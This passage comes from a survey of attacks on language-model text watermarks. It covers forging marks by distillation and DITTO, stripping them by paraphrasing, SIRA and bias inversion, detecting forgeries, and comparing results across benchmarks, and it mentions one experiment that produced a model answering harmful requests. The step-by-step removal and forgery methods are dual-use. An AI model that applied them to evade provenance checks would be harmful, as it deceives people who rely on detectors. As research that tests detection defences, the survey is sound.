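This doesn't break the underlying assumptions, because Christ and Gunn warn that a code with a fixed t is insecure and that t must grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length. For the DeepSeek codewords, the base-2 logarithm is about 14. At t = 14, the detector would tolerate an error rate of only 6%, so a t large enough for security makes an already impractical text scheme even less practical.

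The second attack exploits a faulty implementation. The key generator builds most rows of the public key by adding t − 1 rows from a small starting set. When t is small, two of these rows are likely to be identical. On DeepSeek, every key had an identical pair at t = 3, and 63% did at t = 4. At t = 3, the attack identified all the marked texts with no false positives.

Christ and Gunn introduced this generator as a simpler variant to help explain a proof. Their main definition chooses the secret checks first, then derives the public key. Wang and colleagues' repair also chooses the checks first, which makes identical rows extremely unlikely.

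A faulty key could bring back a form of counting attack. Identical rows link the digits at two positions in the codeword. With e at 20%, the two digits would match 68% or 32% of the time, depending on the mask, instead of 50%. An outsider without the public key could in principle notice this by comparing those positions across a few hundred texts. The link would be far weaker in readable text. No one appears to have published such an attack, but the proof doesn't rule it out because it assumes a correct implementation.

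The third attack recovers the noise that the encoder added, then flips other digits so that the new errors add to the old ones instead of sometimes cancelling them. Wang and colleagues did not run this attack on text, but they calculated that it would take about 10²² operations. That is well below the usual security standard of 2¹²⁸ operations, but far more work than paraphrasing an essay. Meeting the standard would require a codeword of more than 16 million digits, while the longest model outputs they considered provide about 1 million.

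The attacks matter more for images, where pseudorandom codes already work at usable quality. A related scheme hides a codeword in the random noise from which Stable Diffusion generates an image. At t = 3, the setting its designers mostly used, the first two attacks detected 93% and 96% of marked images with no false positives. The third removed the watermark from between 67 and 96 of 100 images, depending on how much it could change each pixel.

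None of these results breaks LPN. However, the first version of Christ and Gunn's paper assumed that planted XOR was hard for a particular number of samples, and a reviewer pointed out that a published theorem disproved this. Christ and Gunn avoided the problem by reducing the number of samples, which did not weaken their results. If someone found an efficient algorithm for LPN itself, changing the parameters or repairing the key generator would not be enough.

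### Forgery, removal and access to a detector

A watermark can be undetectable and still easy to forge. If the provider publishes the encoding key of a pseudorandom code, anyone can use it to mark text from any model. Keeping that key secret prevents this, but not copying or piggyback spoofing.

Undetectability also allows one kind of removal. Christ and colleagues describe a user who asks for a single token, adds it to the text, and asks for the next. Each token must follow the original model's probabilities almost exactly, because otherwise an observer could repeat the request and detect the difference. In their scheme, every request starts a new reply, so the running total never gets high enough to switch the watermark on.

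This attack, like Pang and colleagues' averaging attack on EXP, requires an interface that can continue a partial reply, but it needs only one query per token. Christ and colleagues estimated that generating 8,000 tokens from GPT-4 this way would cost $960 at 2023 prices, compared with $0.48 for an ordinary reply.

The definition also assumes that the observer can't query a detector. If the provider publishes the detection key, anyone can tell marked text from unmarked text, although text quality doesn't suffer. Pang and colleagues found that a detector that only answers queries also helps attackers. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that a watermark can withstand attackers with this access only if the underlying code withstands someone who can query its decoder. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper also proves this stronger security, assuming LPN is hard.

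### Signatures that anyone can check

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, wanted a detector that anyone could run without gaining the ability to forge. They use a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The scheme works as follows:

1. The model writes a short block of ℓ tokens in the ordinary way. This block is the message.
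2. The provider hashes the message and signs the hash.
3. The provider adds error correction to the signature and masks the result so that it looks random.
4. For each digit of the result, the model redraws the next block of ℓ tokens until the block's hash gives that digit.

Each block has about a 50% chance of giving the right digit, so the model needs two tries on average. In some passages the model has no real choice of words, as when "Tyrannosaurus" is almost certain to be followed by "Rex". It can then accept a wrong digit, which is repaired by error correction.

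A signature takes up a lot of text. If the encoded signature had 400 digits and each block had 8 tokens, the message and signature together would take 3,208 tokens. The robustness guarantee holds only if twice that length, or 6,416 consecutive tokens, survives unchanged. Storing several digits in each block would shorten the required text.

The proof that the text looks unmarked to people without the public key also requires every block to be hard to predict. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) contrasts this with Christ and colleagues' scheme, which needs no such assumption. The paper sets the requirement at λ bits of min-entropy per block, which means even the most likely block has a probability of at most 1 in 2^λ. With λ = 128 and 2 bits per token, each block would need 64 tokens, and the example above would grow to 25,664 tokens.

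Error correction gives little protection against editing because each block's hash also depends on all the earlier blocks of the signature, so one changed word scrambles the digits from that point on. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) also consider the scheme especially vulnerable to paraphrasing and translation because it relies on exact tokens. Fairoze and colleagues aimed only for weak robustness because other researchers had shown that strong robustness is impossible in general.

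Fairoze and colleagues implemented the scheme on Mistral 7B and several other models, hiding the signature in characters instead of tokens to avoid tokenization errors. They prevented the model from ending a reply before the signature was complete. They mainly evaluated text quality and speed, because they thought detection and robustness followed directly from the design.

Fairoze and colleagues prove only that a forgery must share ℓ consecutive tokens with genuine output, although they write that it must consist overwhelmingly of copied text. Those ℓ tokens are the signed message. The later blocks carry the signature but are not signed, and the hash function that reads them is public, so in principle someone could keep the 8-token message from the example and fit the same signature into 3,200 tokens of different text. This follows from the design, but no one appears to have tested it. A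 larger ℓ would force a forger to copy more but would also make the signature longer.

Christ and Gunn propose a public algorithm that identifies which parts of a text the model wrote, along with a separate secret detector, kept by the provider, that tolerates edits. A single detector that is public, resists forgery and tolerates edits is harder to build. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) cites later work by Fairoze and co-authors showing that a watermark with such a detector is possible in principle but intractable in practice without more robust embeddings.

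## Copying a watermark by training on its output

An attacker can reproduce a watermark without working out its rule. Training adjusts a language model's next-token probabilities to match the training text as closely as possible. Suppose a watermarked model writes "bank" after "river" 28% of the time, up from 10% without the watermark. A second model trained on that output learns the 28% rate, because nothing in the text shows whether the excess comes from the subject matter or from a secret key. Its output then carries part of the watermark, even though the model samples words in the ordinary way.

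In distillation, a student model learns from text that a teacher model writes. If that text is watermarked, the student can inherit a trace of the watermark, which researchers call radioactivity. A provider can check for this trace to learn whether a rival trained a model on its replies, and a forger can use the student to write text that the provider's detector accepts as watermarked.

A student model learns a watermark's token preference only if the training text repeats it often enough. Schemes keyed to a short context are therefore easier to copy, just as they are easier to attack by counting. But the student uses all the preceding text instead of a fixed window, so it could in principle learn patterns that counting tokens in each context would miss.

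### The first test across families

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) made the first comparison of watermark families in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. They generated 640,000 watermarked samples of 256 tokens each with Llama 2 7B and trained another copy of the model on them. The samples total 164 million tokens, about seven times the most that Jovanović and colleagues collected for the counting attack.

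The table shows how strongly the student's 200-token texts carried the watermark. KGW used δ = 2. The position-keyed scheme is EXP, from Kuditipudi and colleagues, with 256 key entries. Gu and colleagues varied the number of places in the key where a reply could start.

| Scheme | Setting | Median p-value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | h = 0 (Unigram) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 |
| KGW | h = 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 |
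| KGW | h = 2 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Gumbel | h = 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.98 |
| Gumbel | h = 3 | 0.006 | 0.88 |
| Gumbel | h = 4 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| EXP | 1 starting place | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| EXP | 4 starting places | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| EXP | 256 starting places | 0.0001 | 0.97 |

The KGW and Gumbel watermarks quickly became harder to learn as the context grew. The Gumbel scheme, although unbiased, remained learnable at a longer context than KGW, which fits its stronger preference within each context.

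Repetition may have inflated the Gumbel result at h = 2. About a third of the three-token sequences in the student's text were duplicates, and the detection formula counts every repeat. But Gu and colleagues also trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities directly. Only 11% of the sequences in its text were duplicates, and the median p-value was still 2 × 10⁻¹², so the preferences themselves were learnable.

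The EXP result is more surprising, because tallying tokens by context reveals almost nothing about that scheme. If every reply starts at the same place in the key, the tenth token always uses the same key entry, so a student model can learn which tokens are preferred at each position. It can't do this when there are 256 possible starting places. Gu and colleagues speculate that training on whole samples helps, because each sample is consistently aligned with the key. The earlier words of a reply could then help the student predict which key entries come next.

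The p-values don't show how much weaker the copy became, because the test could not give a value below 0.0001. The absolute value of the alignment score used to compute them was 594 for genuine text, 561 for the student with one starting place and 453 for the student with 256. That last score is close to the 423 that gave a p-value of 0.08 in another run, so the student with 256 starting places had learned a small part of the signal.

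Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that two student models inherited almost nothing from the same scheme, with median p-values of 0.31 and 0.32. Their teacher model gave shorter answers and broke the required format more often with the watermark on, which may explain the difference. Whether a student can learn a position-keyed watermark therefore seems to depend heavily on the training text.

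More data strengthened every watermark that Gu and colleagues tried, with no sign of levelling off between 5 million and 164 million tokens. For KGW with h = 2, training five times longer on the teacher's probabilities lowered the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012, so the longer context slowed learning but did not prevent it.

Splitting the training text between two secret keys had the opposite effect, and the student learned a weak version of both keys. For KGW with h = 1, the median p-value rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to between 0.01 and 0.03.

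Gu and colleagues also tried to forge a watermark by training Alpaca-7B on watermarked replies from Llama 2-Chat 7B, leaving out refusals. The Llama model refused every harmful request in their test, while the trained Alpaca gave harmful answers to 71% of them. Those answers had a median length of 593 tokens and a median p-value of 0.002, so a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have failed to detect the watermark in more than half of them. The experiment shows that training can pass the watermark to a model that answers harmful requests, but this method was much weaker than the counting attack at forging individual texts.

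### How inheritance falls with context size

Pan and colleagues measured the effect of context size on both KGW and SynthID-Text. They trained Llama-7B and Llama-3.2-1B on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs generated by a teacher model, GLM-4-9b-chat. They left out SynthID-Text's caching, so its watermark was stronger than in the unbiased version.

The table shows median p-values for Llama-7B when the detector pooled a million tokens of its output.

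| Context size | KGW | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰²⁸ |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵³⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁷ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

As with the counting attack, longer contexts recur less often, so more of the contexts in the student's own text were unfamiliar. When a context made up less than about one in 20,000 of those in the training data, the student's choice of next token looked almost unmarked. SynthID-Text normally uses the four preceding tokens as context, which is more than the longest context at which Pan and colleagues could detect an inherited watermark.

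The cut-off isn't sharp, though. Llama-3.2-1B clearly inherited SynthID-Text with a context of two tokens (p = 2 × 10⁻³²). The test also scored unmarked text lower than expected, giving it a p-value of 0.99 instead of about 0.5. Llama-7B's p-value of 0.58 therefore corresponds to a test score roughly two standard deviations above that of unmarked text, which could be a faint trace of the watermark.

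Two KGW variants show that, as with Adaptive Stealing, the number of tokens controlling the list matters more than how far back they reach. Ordinary KGW with h = 2 hashes the two preceding tokens together. MinHash uses only the one with the lower token ID, and SkipHash uses only the earlier one. For Llama-7B, the p-values were 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ for MinHash and 4 × 10⁻³⁹ for SkipHash, compared with 2 × 10⁻²³ for ordinary KGW.

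Inheritance is less useful to a forger than these tiny p-values make it look. For KGW with h = 1, the median p-value over 10,000 tokens was 4 × 10⁻²⁸, which corresponds to a z-score of about 11. Since the z-score grows with the square root of the length, a 200-token text from the same student model would average only about 1.5, far below the usual threshold of 4. A forger usually needs a single text to pass, whereas a provider looking for copying can pool a rival's output.

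*TextSeal* presents inheritance as a benefit and reports it at a context size of three, where Pan and colleagues found none. A 14-billion-parameter teacher wrote watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers kept between 1,991 and 2,408 solutions for each watermark and trained Qwen2.5-3B on them. They then fed the same solutions to the student, recorded the token it ranked first at each position, and scored those tokens with the secret key.

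Pooling 1.4 to 2.2 million distinct choices gave p-values of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text, 2 × 10⁻²⁵ for the Gumbel scheme and 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal. This test fed in the training solutions, so the student had already seen every context. Pan and colleagues let their students write freely on new prompts, which explains much of the contrast with their results.

TextSeal led partly because it had more usable solutions than the Gumbel scheme, and its detector also gave more weight to positions with more choice. When the researchers equalised the amount of training data, the ordinary Gumbel scheme had the strongest signal. A separate comparison of weightings gives TextSeal a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ in what appears to be the same experiment, so the exact strength of its signal is uncertain. The researchers never scored text written by the student, so none of these figures shows that a student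 could forge a text.

### Subtracting the inherited watermark

A company that trains a student model on watermarked replies may want to remove the watermark the student picks up while keeping what it has learned. Pan and colleagues do this by comparing the student before and after training. They run both versions on many passages that end in the same word or words, such as "the", and average the probability each version gives to each possible next token.

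Across 1,000 passages ending in "the", the changes due to knowledge varied with the rest of the passage, while the changes due to a one-token watermark stayed similar. So averaging the changes leaves mostly the watermark.

Each token's score is its average probability after training divided by its average probability before, capped at 2, then halved. If training raised the average from 10% to 18%, the ratio would be 1.8 and the score 0.9. A token whose probability fell scores zero. The counting attack uses the same ratio, but with word counts instead of model probabilities. Pan and colleagues combine the scores for several context lengths, give more weight to frequent contexts, and lower the logits of high-scoring tokens as the student model generates text.

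An attacker can use the method without knowing whether the teacher used KGW or SynthID-Text. With a context of one token, it raised the p-value for 30,000 tokens of Llama-7B's output from 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ to 0.012 for KGW and from 2 × 10⁻²⁸ to 0.044 for SynthID-Text. The student's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by at most 5%. Paraphrasing the training text with the stolen scores removed the trace more completely, but lowered the MT-Bench score by 26% to 51%.

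Pan and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the watermark as thoroughly eliminated. For KGW, the p-value after treatment was 0.10 with 10,000 tokens, 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.01 with 30,000, so a provider who collected more output would probably still detect the watermark.

Training on text from more than one teacher can hide a watermark without any such treatment. When half the training data came from a KGW teacher with the opposite green lists, the detection p-value at 10,000 tokens rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28.

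### Adding it to another model

An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, reverse the sign. Their attack has three steps:

1. Train a student on replies from the marked model.
2. Run the student before and after training on those replies, and average the change in each token's logit, both over all contexts and separately for each set of preceding words.
3. Add the averaged changes, scaled up, to the logits of the model that will write the forgery.

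The scaling compensates for the student learning the watermark only weakly. Suppose training raised the logit of "bank" after "river" by 0.3 on average. The odds of the student choosing "bank" would then rise by a factor of only 1.35. If the forger multiplies that increase by 4, to 1.2, the odds would rise by a factor of 3.3.

An and colleagues trained a student model on about 10,000 replies, then wrote the forgeries with a fresh copy of the student's original model. They paired a Llama 3B student with an 8B teacher, and a 1B student with a 3B teacher. The KGW watermark had δ = 3 and depended on one preceding token. One set of prompts came from Dolly, a public collection of varied instructions that they also used for training, and the other set asked for book reports.

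The table shows the share of texts that passed at a stated false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Scheme | Prompts | Forger's model | Untrained model | Training alone | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Dolly | 3B | 9% | 55% | 64% |
| KGW | Dolly | 1B | 7% | 41% | 75% |
| KGW | Book reports | 3B | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| KGW | Book reports | 1B | 3% | 90% | 97% |
| SynthID-Text | Dolly | 3B | 2% | 36% | 80% |
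| SynthID-Text | Dolly | 1B | 10% | 32% | 81% |
| SynthID-Text | Book reports | 3B | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| SynthID-Text | Book reports | 1B | 3% | 10% | 1% |

Adding the averaged changes always worked better against KGW than training alone. De-Mark, without access to token probabilities, produced forgeries that passed 70% to 90% of the time in the same four settings. DITTO also worked when the teacher was GPT-OSS 20B or Phi-4 14B, which are from different model families, but only 35% to 42% of those forgeries passed.

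On Dolly prompts, the SynthID-Text results are far better than the 15% the ETH Zurich team reached with the counting attack. But An and colleagues reported some figures inconsistently. Their main comparison gives 85% instead of 64% for KGW on Dolly with the 3B model, and another table gives 87% instead of 81% for SynthID-Text with the 1B model.

A larger problem appears in the column for the untrained model. Up to one in ten of its unmarked texts passed, but only about one in 1,000 should pass at a true false positive rate of 0.1%. The thresholds were evidently too lenient for this text, so the forgeries would pass less often with a properly set detector. The gap between 10% and 81% is still large enough to show that the attack added a real signal.

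Repetition could be one cause if the detector counted repeated phrases more than once. One published example forgery, about beach holidays, contains the phrase "the best time to visit" five times in one paragraph.

This also weakens the claim that DITTO preserves quality. An and colleagues base that claim on perplexity, which did not rise steadily as they strengthened the attack. Gu and colleagues point out that repetitive text also has low perplexity. The examples contain factual errors too, though small models make such errors without any attack.

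### How far DITTO generalises

An and colleagues conclude that DITTO has "a universal ability to learn and imitate artificial statistical bias". They based this on the SynthID-Text results for Dolly, which they chose because the attack had been most stable there. On book reports, only 8% of forgeries passed with the 3B model and 1% with the 1B model. That 1% is lower than the 1B model's rate without any attack, and training alone did better.

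Context size may explain the difference from KGW. Under a one-token rule, a student model that learns which tokens the watermark favours after "the" can use them in a book report as easily as in an answer about holidays. SynthID-Text's usual rule depends on four tokens, and phrases of that length carry over much less from one subject to another. If An and colleagues kept the usual setting, the success on Dolly may depend on stock phrases that recur in the training replies. Testing several context sizes on both sets of prompts would show whether this is right.

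The attack's own model of a watermark limits it further. An and colleagues write the marked logits as

l′(c) = l(c) + δ(c),

where c is the preceding text, l the ordinary logits and δ a shift determined by c. They then estimate δ by averaging over all texts that end in the same words. This works if the same words bring back roughly the same shift.

KGW fits the formula exactly because it adds a constant bonus to green tokens. SynthID-Text fits it approximately, because the size of each boost also depends on the other candidates' probabilities, so an average captures only the typical preference.

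This step does not suit EXP, because EXP's shift depends on the position in the key and largely averages out over many replies, as it does in the counting attack. The step would also discard anything the student had learned about position. In Christ and colleagues' undetectable scheme, the long seed almost never recurs, so there is no repeated shift to average. SemStamp favours sentences by meaning, which an average over short runs of words would capture poorly.

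DITTO therefore shows direct transfer between two schemes that share a property. *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks* (2025) also reports that an enhanced form of distillation produces stronger forgeries than ordinary distillation. It covers KGW, Unigram and SynthID-Text, whose token preferences either recur after the same preceding words or never change, so it provides no evidence about other kinds of rule.

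### Exposing learned forgeries

A forger who learns a watermark from samples learns it better for phrases that appear often in those samples. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) uses this unevenness to tell forgeries from genuine output. In a forged text, green tokens should be more common in those phrases than in rare ones. The real watermark uses the key, so it works equally well in both.

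Their test records whether each token is green and how often it and the preceding h tokens occur together in a large collection of ordinary text. This collection stands in for the forger's training data, which the provider doesn't have. The test then calculates the rank correlation between the two values.

Genuine text doesn't have a correlation of exactly zero, because common phrases often leave the model little choice, which weakens the watermark there. To allow for this, the provider gives the marked model the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text and has it write a continuation. If S is the correlation in the rest of the suspicious text and S′ the correlation in the new continuation, the test statistic is roughly

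Z = (S − S′) / √(1/T + 1/T′),

where T and T′ are the two lengths in tokens. A difference of 0.1 gives a Z of 2.2 with 1,000 tokens on each side, and 3.9 with 3,000.

The table shows the share of KGW forgeries that the test detected while wrongly flagging about 1% of genuine texts as forgeries. All the forgeries had already passed the ordinary detector. For h = 3, the watermark was stronger (δ = 4 instead of 2).

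| Forgery method | Context size | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting attack | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting attack | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Counting attack | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Training on output | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Training on output | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Gloaguen and colleagues left training on the output out of their experiments at h = 3 because it didn't produce reliable forgeries there. Their test works on both methods because both learn from a limited sample. A forger gains little by using the same model as the provider or by collecting more text. With nine times as much training data, the share of forged 1,000-token texts that the test exposed fell only from 94% to 87%.

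The test's main practical weakness is that it needs long texts. On another set of prompts, it detected only 3% to 25% of 200-token forgeries. A provider can join several texts from one source, such as posts from the same account, but a single short forgery would usually go undetected. The provider must also run the model again for each investigation. Ordinary editing is less of a problem, since false accusations stayed near the intended rate when a fifth of the text was human writing or when DIPPER had paraphrased it.

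The test also extends beyond green lists. For the Gumbel scheme with h = 3 or 4, Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the token's colour with a score based on its r value and detected about 90% of student-written forgeries at 500 tokens. The false positive rate was about 2% instead of the intended 1%. EXP has no fixed context whose frequency the test can measure, so they used the five preceding tokens as a rough substitute. They detected 65% of EXP forgeries with four starting places and 30% with 256.

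They excluded Unigram because a forger can learn its single green list completely, leaving no gaps in the forger's knowledge to detect. The ETH Zurich team's later work found similar traces in counting-attack forgeries of SynthID-Text. No one appears to have tried the test on DITTO. Since DITTO gives more weight to frequent words, its forgeries might show the correlation clearly.

The test can't detect piggyback spoofing, where most of the text is genuine. Gloaguen and colleagues also don't guarantee that it works against a forger who knows about it, and they suggest that attacks designed to learn the lists adaptively might not leave these traces.

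## Rewriting attacks that need no knowledge of the scheme

Counting and distillation require an attacker to learn something about how the key affects the text, but removing a watermark does not. Token-level detectors in every family test for particular tokens in particular places, so replacing enough tokens destroys the evidence even if the attacker doesn't know which tokens the detector tests for.

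### How much damage one edit does

In schemes keyed to the preceding h tokens, replacing one token also changes the random values at the next h positions, so a single edit can affect up to h + 1 scored positions. That is one position under Unigram (h = 0), two under KGW with h = 1, and five under SynthID-Text (h = 4).

If an editor replaces a random share e of the tokens, about (1 − e)^(h+1) of the positions keep their signal, and the expected z falls in the same proportion. To bring a marked text from z = 8 down to a detection threshold of 4, the editor has to remove the signal from half the positions, which means replacing 50% of the tokens when h = 0, 29% when h = 1, and 13% when h = 4.

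Context size matters less when the rewrite is thorough. If a paraphraser replaces 70% of the tokens, the expected z falls to 2.4 even with h = 0, and all three schemes fail to detect the text.

### What each attack needs

The simplest attack is a paraphrase by DIPPER or a general-purpose language model.

More selective attacks try to change the tokens that carry most of the watermark, which are usually the surprising ones because the signal is weak in predictable text. Self-information measures surprise as −log₂ p, where p is the probability a language model gives the token. A token with a 50% chance has 1 bit, and one with a 1% chance has 6.6 bits. SIRA, a 2025 attack by Yixin Cheng and co-authors, uses a public language model to find the surprising parts of a text, masks them and has a model rewrite them. Bias inversion instead rewrites the whole text while steering the rewriting model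 away from the surprising tokens.

Smoothing, by Hongyan Chang and co-authors, uses the marked model's token scores to find the tokens that contribute most to the signal, then edits them individually. B4 guides its rewrite with a learned approximation of the marked model's probabilities, so Li and colleagues class it as a stealing-based attack.

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the marked text |
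|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | A paraphrasing model |
| SIRA | A public language model that can measure surprise |
| Bias inversion | A rewriting model whose token probabilities the attacker can adjust |
| Random walk | The original prompt and a judge of text quality |
| Smoothing | The original prompt and the marked model's token scores |
| B4 | The original prompt and a collection of the marked model's replies |
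| Character changes | Nothing |

Bias inversion is the attack most clearly based on green lists, because its designers justified it with a theorem about green tokens. SIRA relies on surprise and smoothing on token scores, neither of which requires a green list. B4 doesn't need one either, but Li and colleagues tested it only on KGW, so their results don't show whether it works on other watermark families.

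### Removal with and without acceptable quality

In *MarkSec* (September 2026), Li and colleagues compared five of these attacks on six schemes: KGW, Unigram, SIR, Hu and colleagues' Unbiased Watermark, DiPmark and SynthID-Text. They generated watermarked text with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of 100 prompts, and collected 26,096 attacked texts. They set the detectors to a target false positive rate of 1%.

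They report two success rates. Raw removal is the share of texts that the detector recognised before the attack but not after it. The stricter rate also requires a score of at least 3 out of 5 from Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text.

The table shows results for prompts from web text, averaged across the target models. The stricter rate is in brackets. The smoothing result for KGW covers only Llama and Qwen.

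| Attack | KGW | Unbiased | DiPmark | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER | 80% (65%) | 96% (74%) | 96% (59%) | 78% (65%) |
| General language model | 79% (69%) | 95% (78%) | 94% (70%) | 89% (82%) |
| SIRA | 87% (53%) | 97% (54%) | 94% (47%) | 86% (57%) |
| Random walk | 68% (33%) | 85% (45%) | 87% (37%) | 85% (44%) |
| Smoothing | 57% (30%) | 91% (32%) | 98% (32%) | 95% (29%) |

Smoothing removes the SynthID-Text watermark more often than any other attack, with 91% to 100% success depending on the model, but it rarely leaves acceptable text. On the Llama and Qwen texts, it removed the watermark from 186 of the 191 that the detector had recognised, and only 49 of those 186 passed the quality check. Rewriting with a general language model removed it from 178 of 192, and 170 of those passed. Smoothing therefore gave a worse result even though it requires more access, since it needs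 the marked model's token scores.

The quality check also changes the ranking of SIRA, which had the highest average removal rate across the six schemes before the check. The quality of its rewrites depended heavily on which model had written the text. On SynthID-Text, SIRA removed the watermark with acceptable quality from 87% of Qwen's texts but only 43% of Llama's and 40% of Mistral's.

The stricter rate can make a weak watermark look robust because it divides by all texts, while raw removal counts only texts that the detector recognised before the attack. With DIPPER on Llama text, the stricter rate was lower for DiPmark (49%) than for KGW (63%) because the detector had recognised only 57% of the DiPmark texts at the start, compared with 93% for KGW. Among recognised texts, DIPPER removed the watermark with acceptable quality from 86% for DiPmark and 68% for KGW.

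In the extreme case of SIR, the detector recognised almost none of the texts generated from the Dolly prompts before any attack. Every attack therefore has a stricter success rate of 0%, even though there was hardly any watermark to remove.

The comparison is fairer if it counts only the texts that were recognised as watermarked before rewriting. On this measure, the general language model succeeded with acceptable quality on about 72% of web texts for KGW, 85% for SynthID-Text, 88% for DiPmark and 89% for the Unbiased Watermark.

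The three unbiased schemes are therefore easier to remove than KGW, but their larger context size probably explains much of the gap. SynthID-Text used four preceding tokens here and the other two commonly use five, while the main KGW results appear to use one. Raising KGW's context from one token to three increased DIPPER's success rate on Llama text, by the stricter measure, from about 60% to 80%. That is higher than its rate on the same model against SynthID-Text (67%) or the Unbiased Watermark (71%).

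Prometheus is an imperfect judge, and no independent human readers checked the texts. Li and colleagues screened the outputs for empty, repetitive or unrelated text and found 254 invalid ones, but excluding them removed only 20 successes. Raising the pass mark to 4 lowered the general language model's success on SynthID-Text from 85% to 77% for Llama and Qwen. Its lead over the other attacks on web text therefore doesn't depend on the pass mark.

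### Bias inversion on seven schemes

Hwang and colleagues start from a detector that counts green tokens. If a rewriting model's average chance of choosing a green token is at least m below the share needed for detection, they prove that the chance of detection is at most

exp(−Nm²/2),

where N is the number of tokens. For KGW with half the vocabulary green, 230 tokens and a threshold of z = 4, a text needs about 63% green tokens to be detected. A rewriter that chooses green tokens 43% of the time has a margin of 0.2, and the bound is about 1%.

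The bound is loose. For an ordinary writer who picks green tokens exactly half the time, the margin is 0.13 and the upper bound on the detection rate is 13.5%, but the real rate is about 3 in 100,000 under the normal approximation. The theorem shows why a small, consistent reduction in green tokens is enough to evade detection, but it doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed.

The attacker doesn't know which tokens are green, so bias inversion instead lowers the probability of the surprising tokens in the original text. This can also work against the Gumbel scheme, which has no green list, because its signal is also strongest where the next token is hard to predict.

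The table shows the share of texts that escaped detection at each scheme's default threshold after Llama 3.1 8B rewrote them. The marked texts had 230 tokens and came from OPT-1.3B. UPV is a green-list scheme with a neural network detector, and EWD gives more weight to green tokens where the model had more choice.

| Scheme | Plain paraphrase | DIPPER | SIRA | Bias inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
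| KGW | 89% | 94% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Unigram | 73% | 61% | 95% | 99.4% |
| UPV | 73% | 81% | 88% | 99.8% |
| EWD | 93% | 93% | 99.8% | 100% |
| SIR | 54% | 56% | 73% | 99.6% |
| DiPmark | 99.8% | 99% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Gumbel | 81% | 91% | 95% | 99.8% |

The Gumbel result is the clearest evidence that an attack motivated by green lists can transfer directly. The DiPmark result provides little evidence about transfer, because a plain paraphrase already removed nearly every watermark.

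Paraphrasing results depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. With plain paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini, only 32% of Gumbel texts and 24% of SIR texts escaped detection, compared with 81% and 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini probably kept more of the original wording. With bias inversion, GPT-4o-mini removed at least 98% of the watermarks in every scheme, so a watermark that survives plain paraphrasing may not survive an attack that pushes the same model away from the original words.

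Avoiding the original words may matter more than finding the most surprising ones. On SIR, discouraging every token in the original text removed 99.0% of watermarks, compared with 99.6% when the attack targeted only the more surprising half. Targeting mainly improved quality, raising the average score for preserved meaning from 4.15 to 4.24 out of 5 and making the text more fluent.

Plain paraphrasing scored 4.76 on the same scale, so bias inversion loses some meaning. Stronger suppression lost more meaning without removing more watermarks. At the strongest setting, removal was still 99.6%, but the score fell to 2.94. SIRA did much worse on longer texts. On 600-token SIR texts from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 1.33 for meaning, compared with 4.14 for bias inversion. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector still flagged 21% of SIRA's texts and 4% of bias inversion's.

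These results aren't directly comparable with *MarkSec*'s, because Hwang and colleagues report removal and average quality separately and don't say how many individual texts met both standards.

### Which designs withstand editing

*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares schemes on a platform called WaterPark, which covered 10 watermarks and 12 attacks by May 2025. The table shows the share of watermarked texts still detected at a 1% false positive rate. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the texts, which are summaries of academic papers. The last two columns cover the stronger of two DIPPER settings and translation into French and back.

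| Scheme | Unedited | Typing errors | Synonyms | DIPPER | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99% | 22% | 89% | 49% | 22% |
| Unigram | 99% | 93% | 98% | 88% | 92% |
| EXP (position-keyed) | 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 74% | 98% |
| Gumbel | 99.6% | 96% | 99% | 56% | 67% |
| Unbiased | 98% | 3% | 92% | 10% | 26% |
| SIR | 98% | 32% | 44% | 30% | 0% |

Unigram and EXP were the most robust to paraphrasing, and neither derives its random values from the preceding words. Liang and colleagues compared KGW with Unigram to isolate the effect of using the preceding words, and found that Unigram did better under most attacks.

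Unigram's advantage over KGW may not hold against every rewriter. In Li and colleagues' web-text results, a general language model removed 84% of Unigram watermarks and 79% of KGW watermarks. A rewriter that replaces most of the wording also removes Unigram's signal, even though Unigram's green list never changes.

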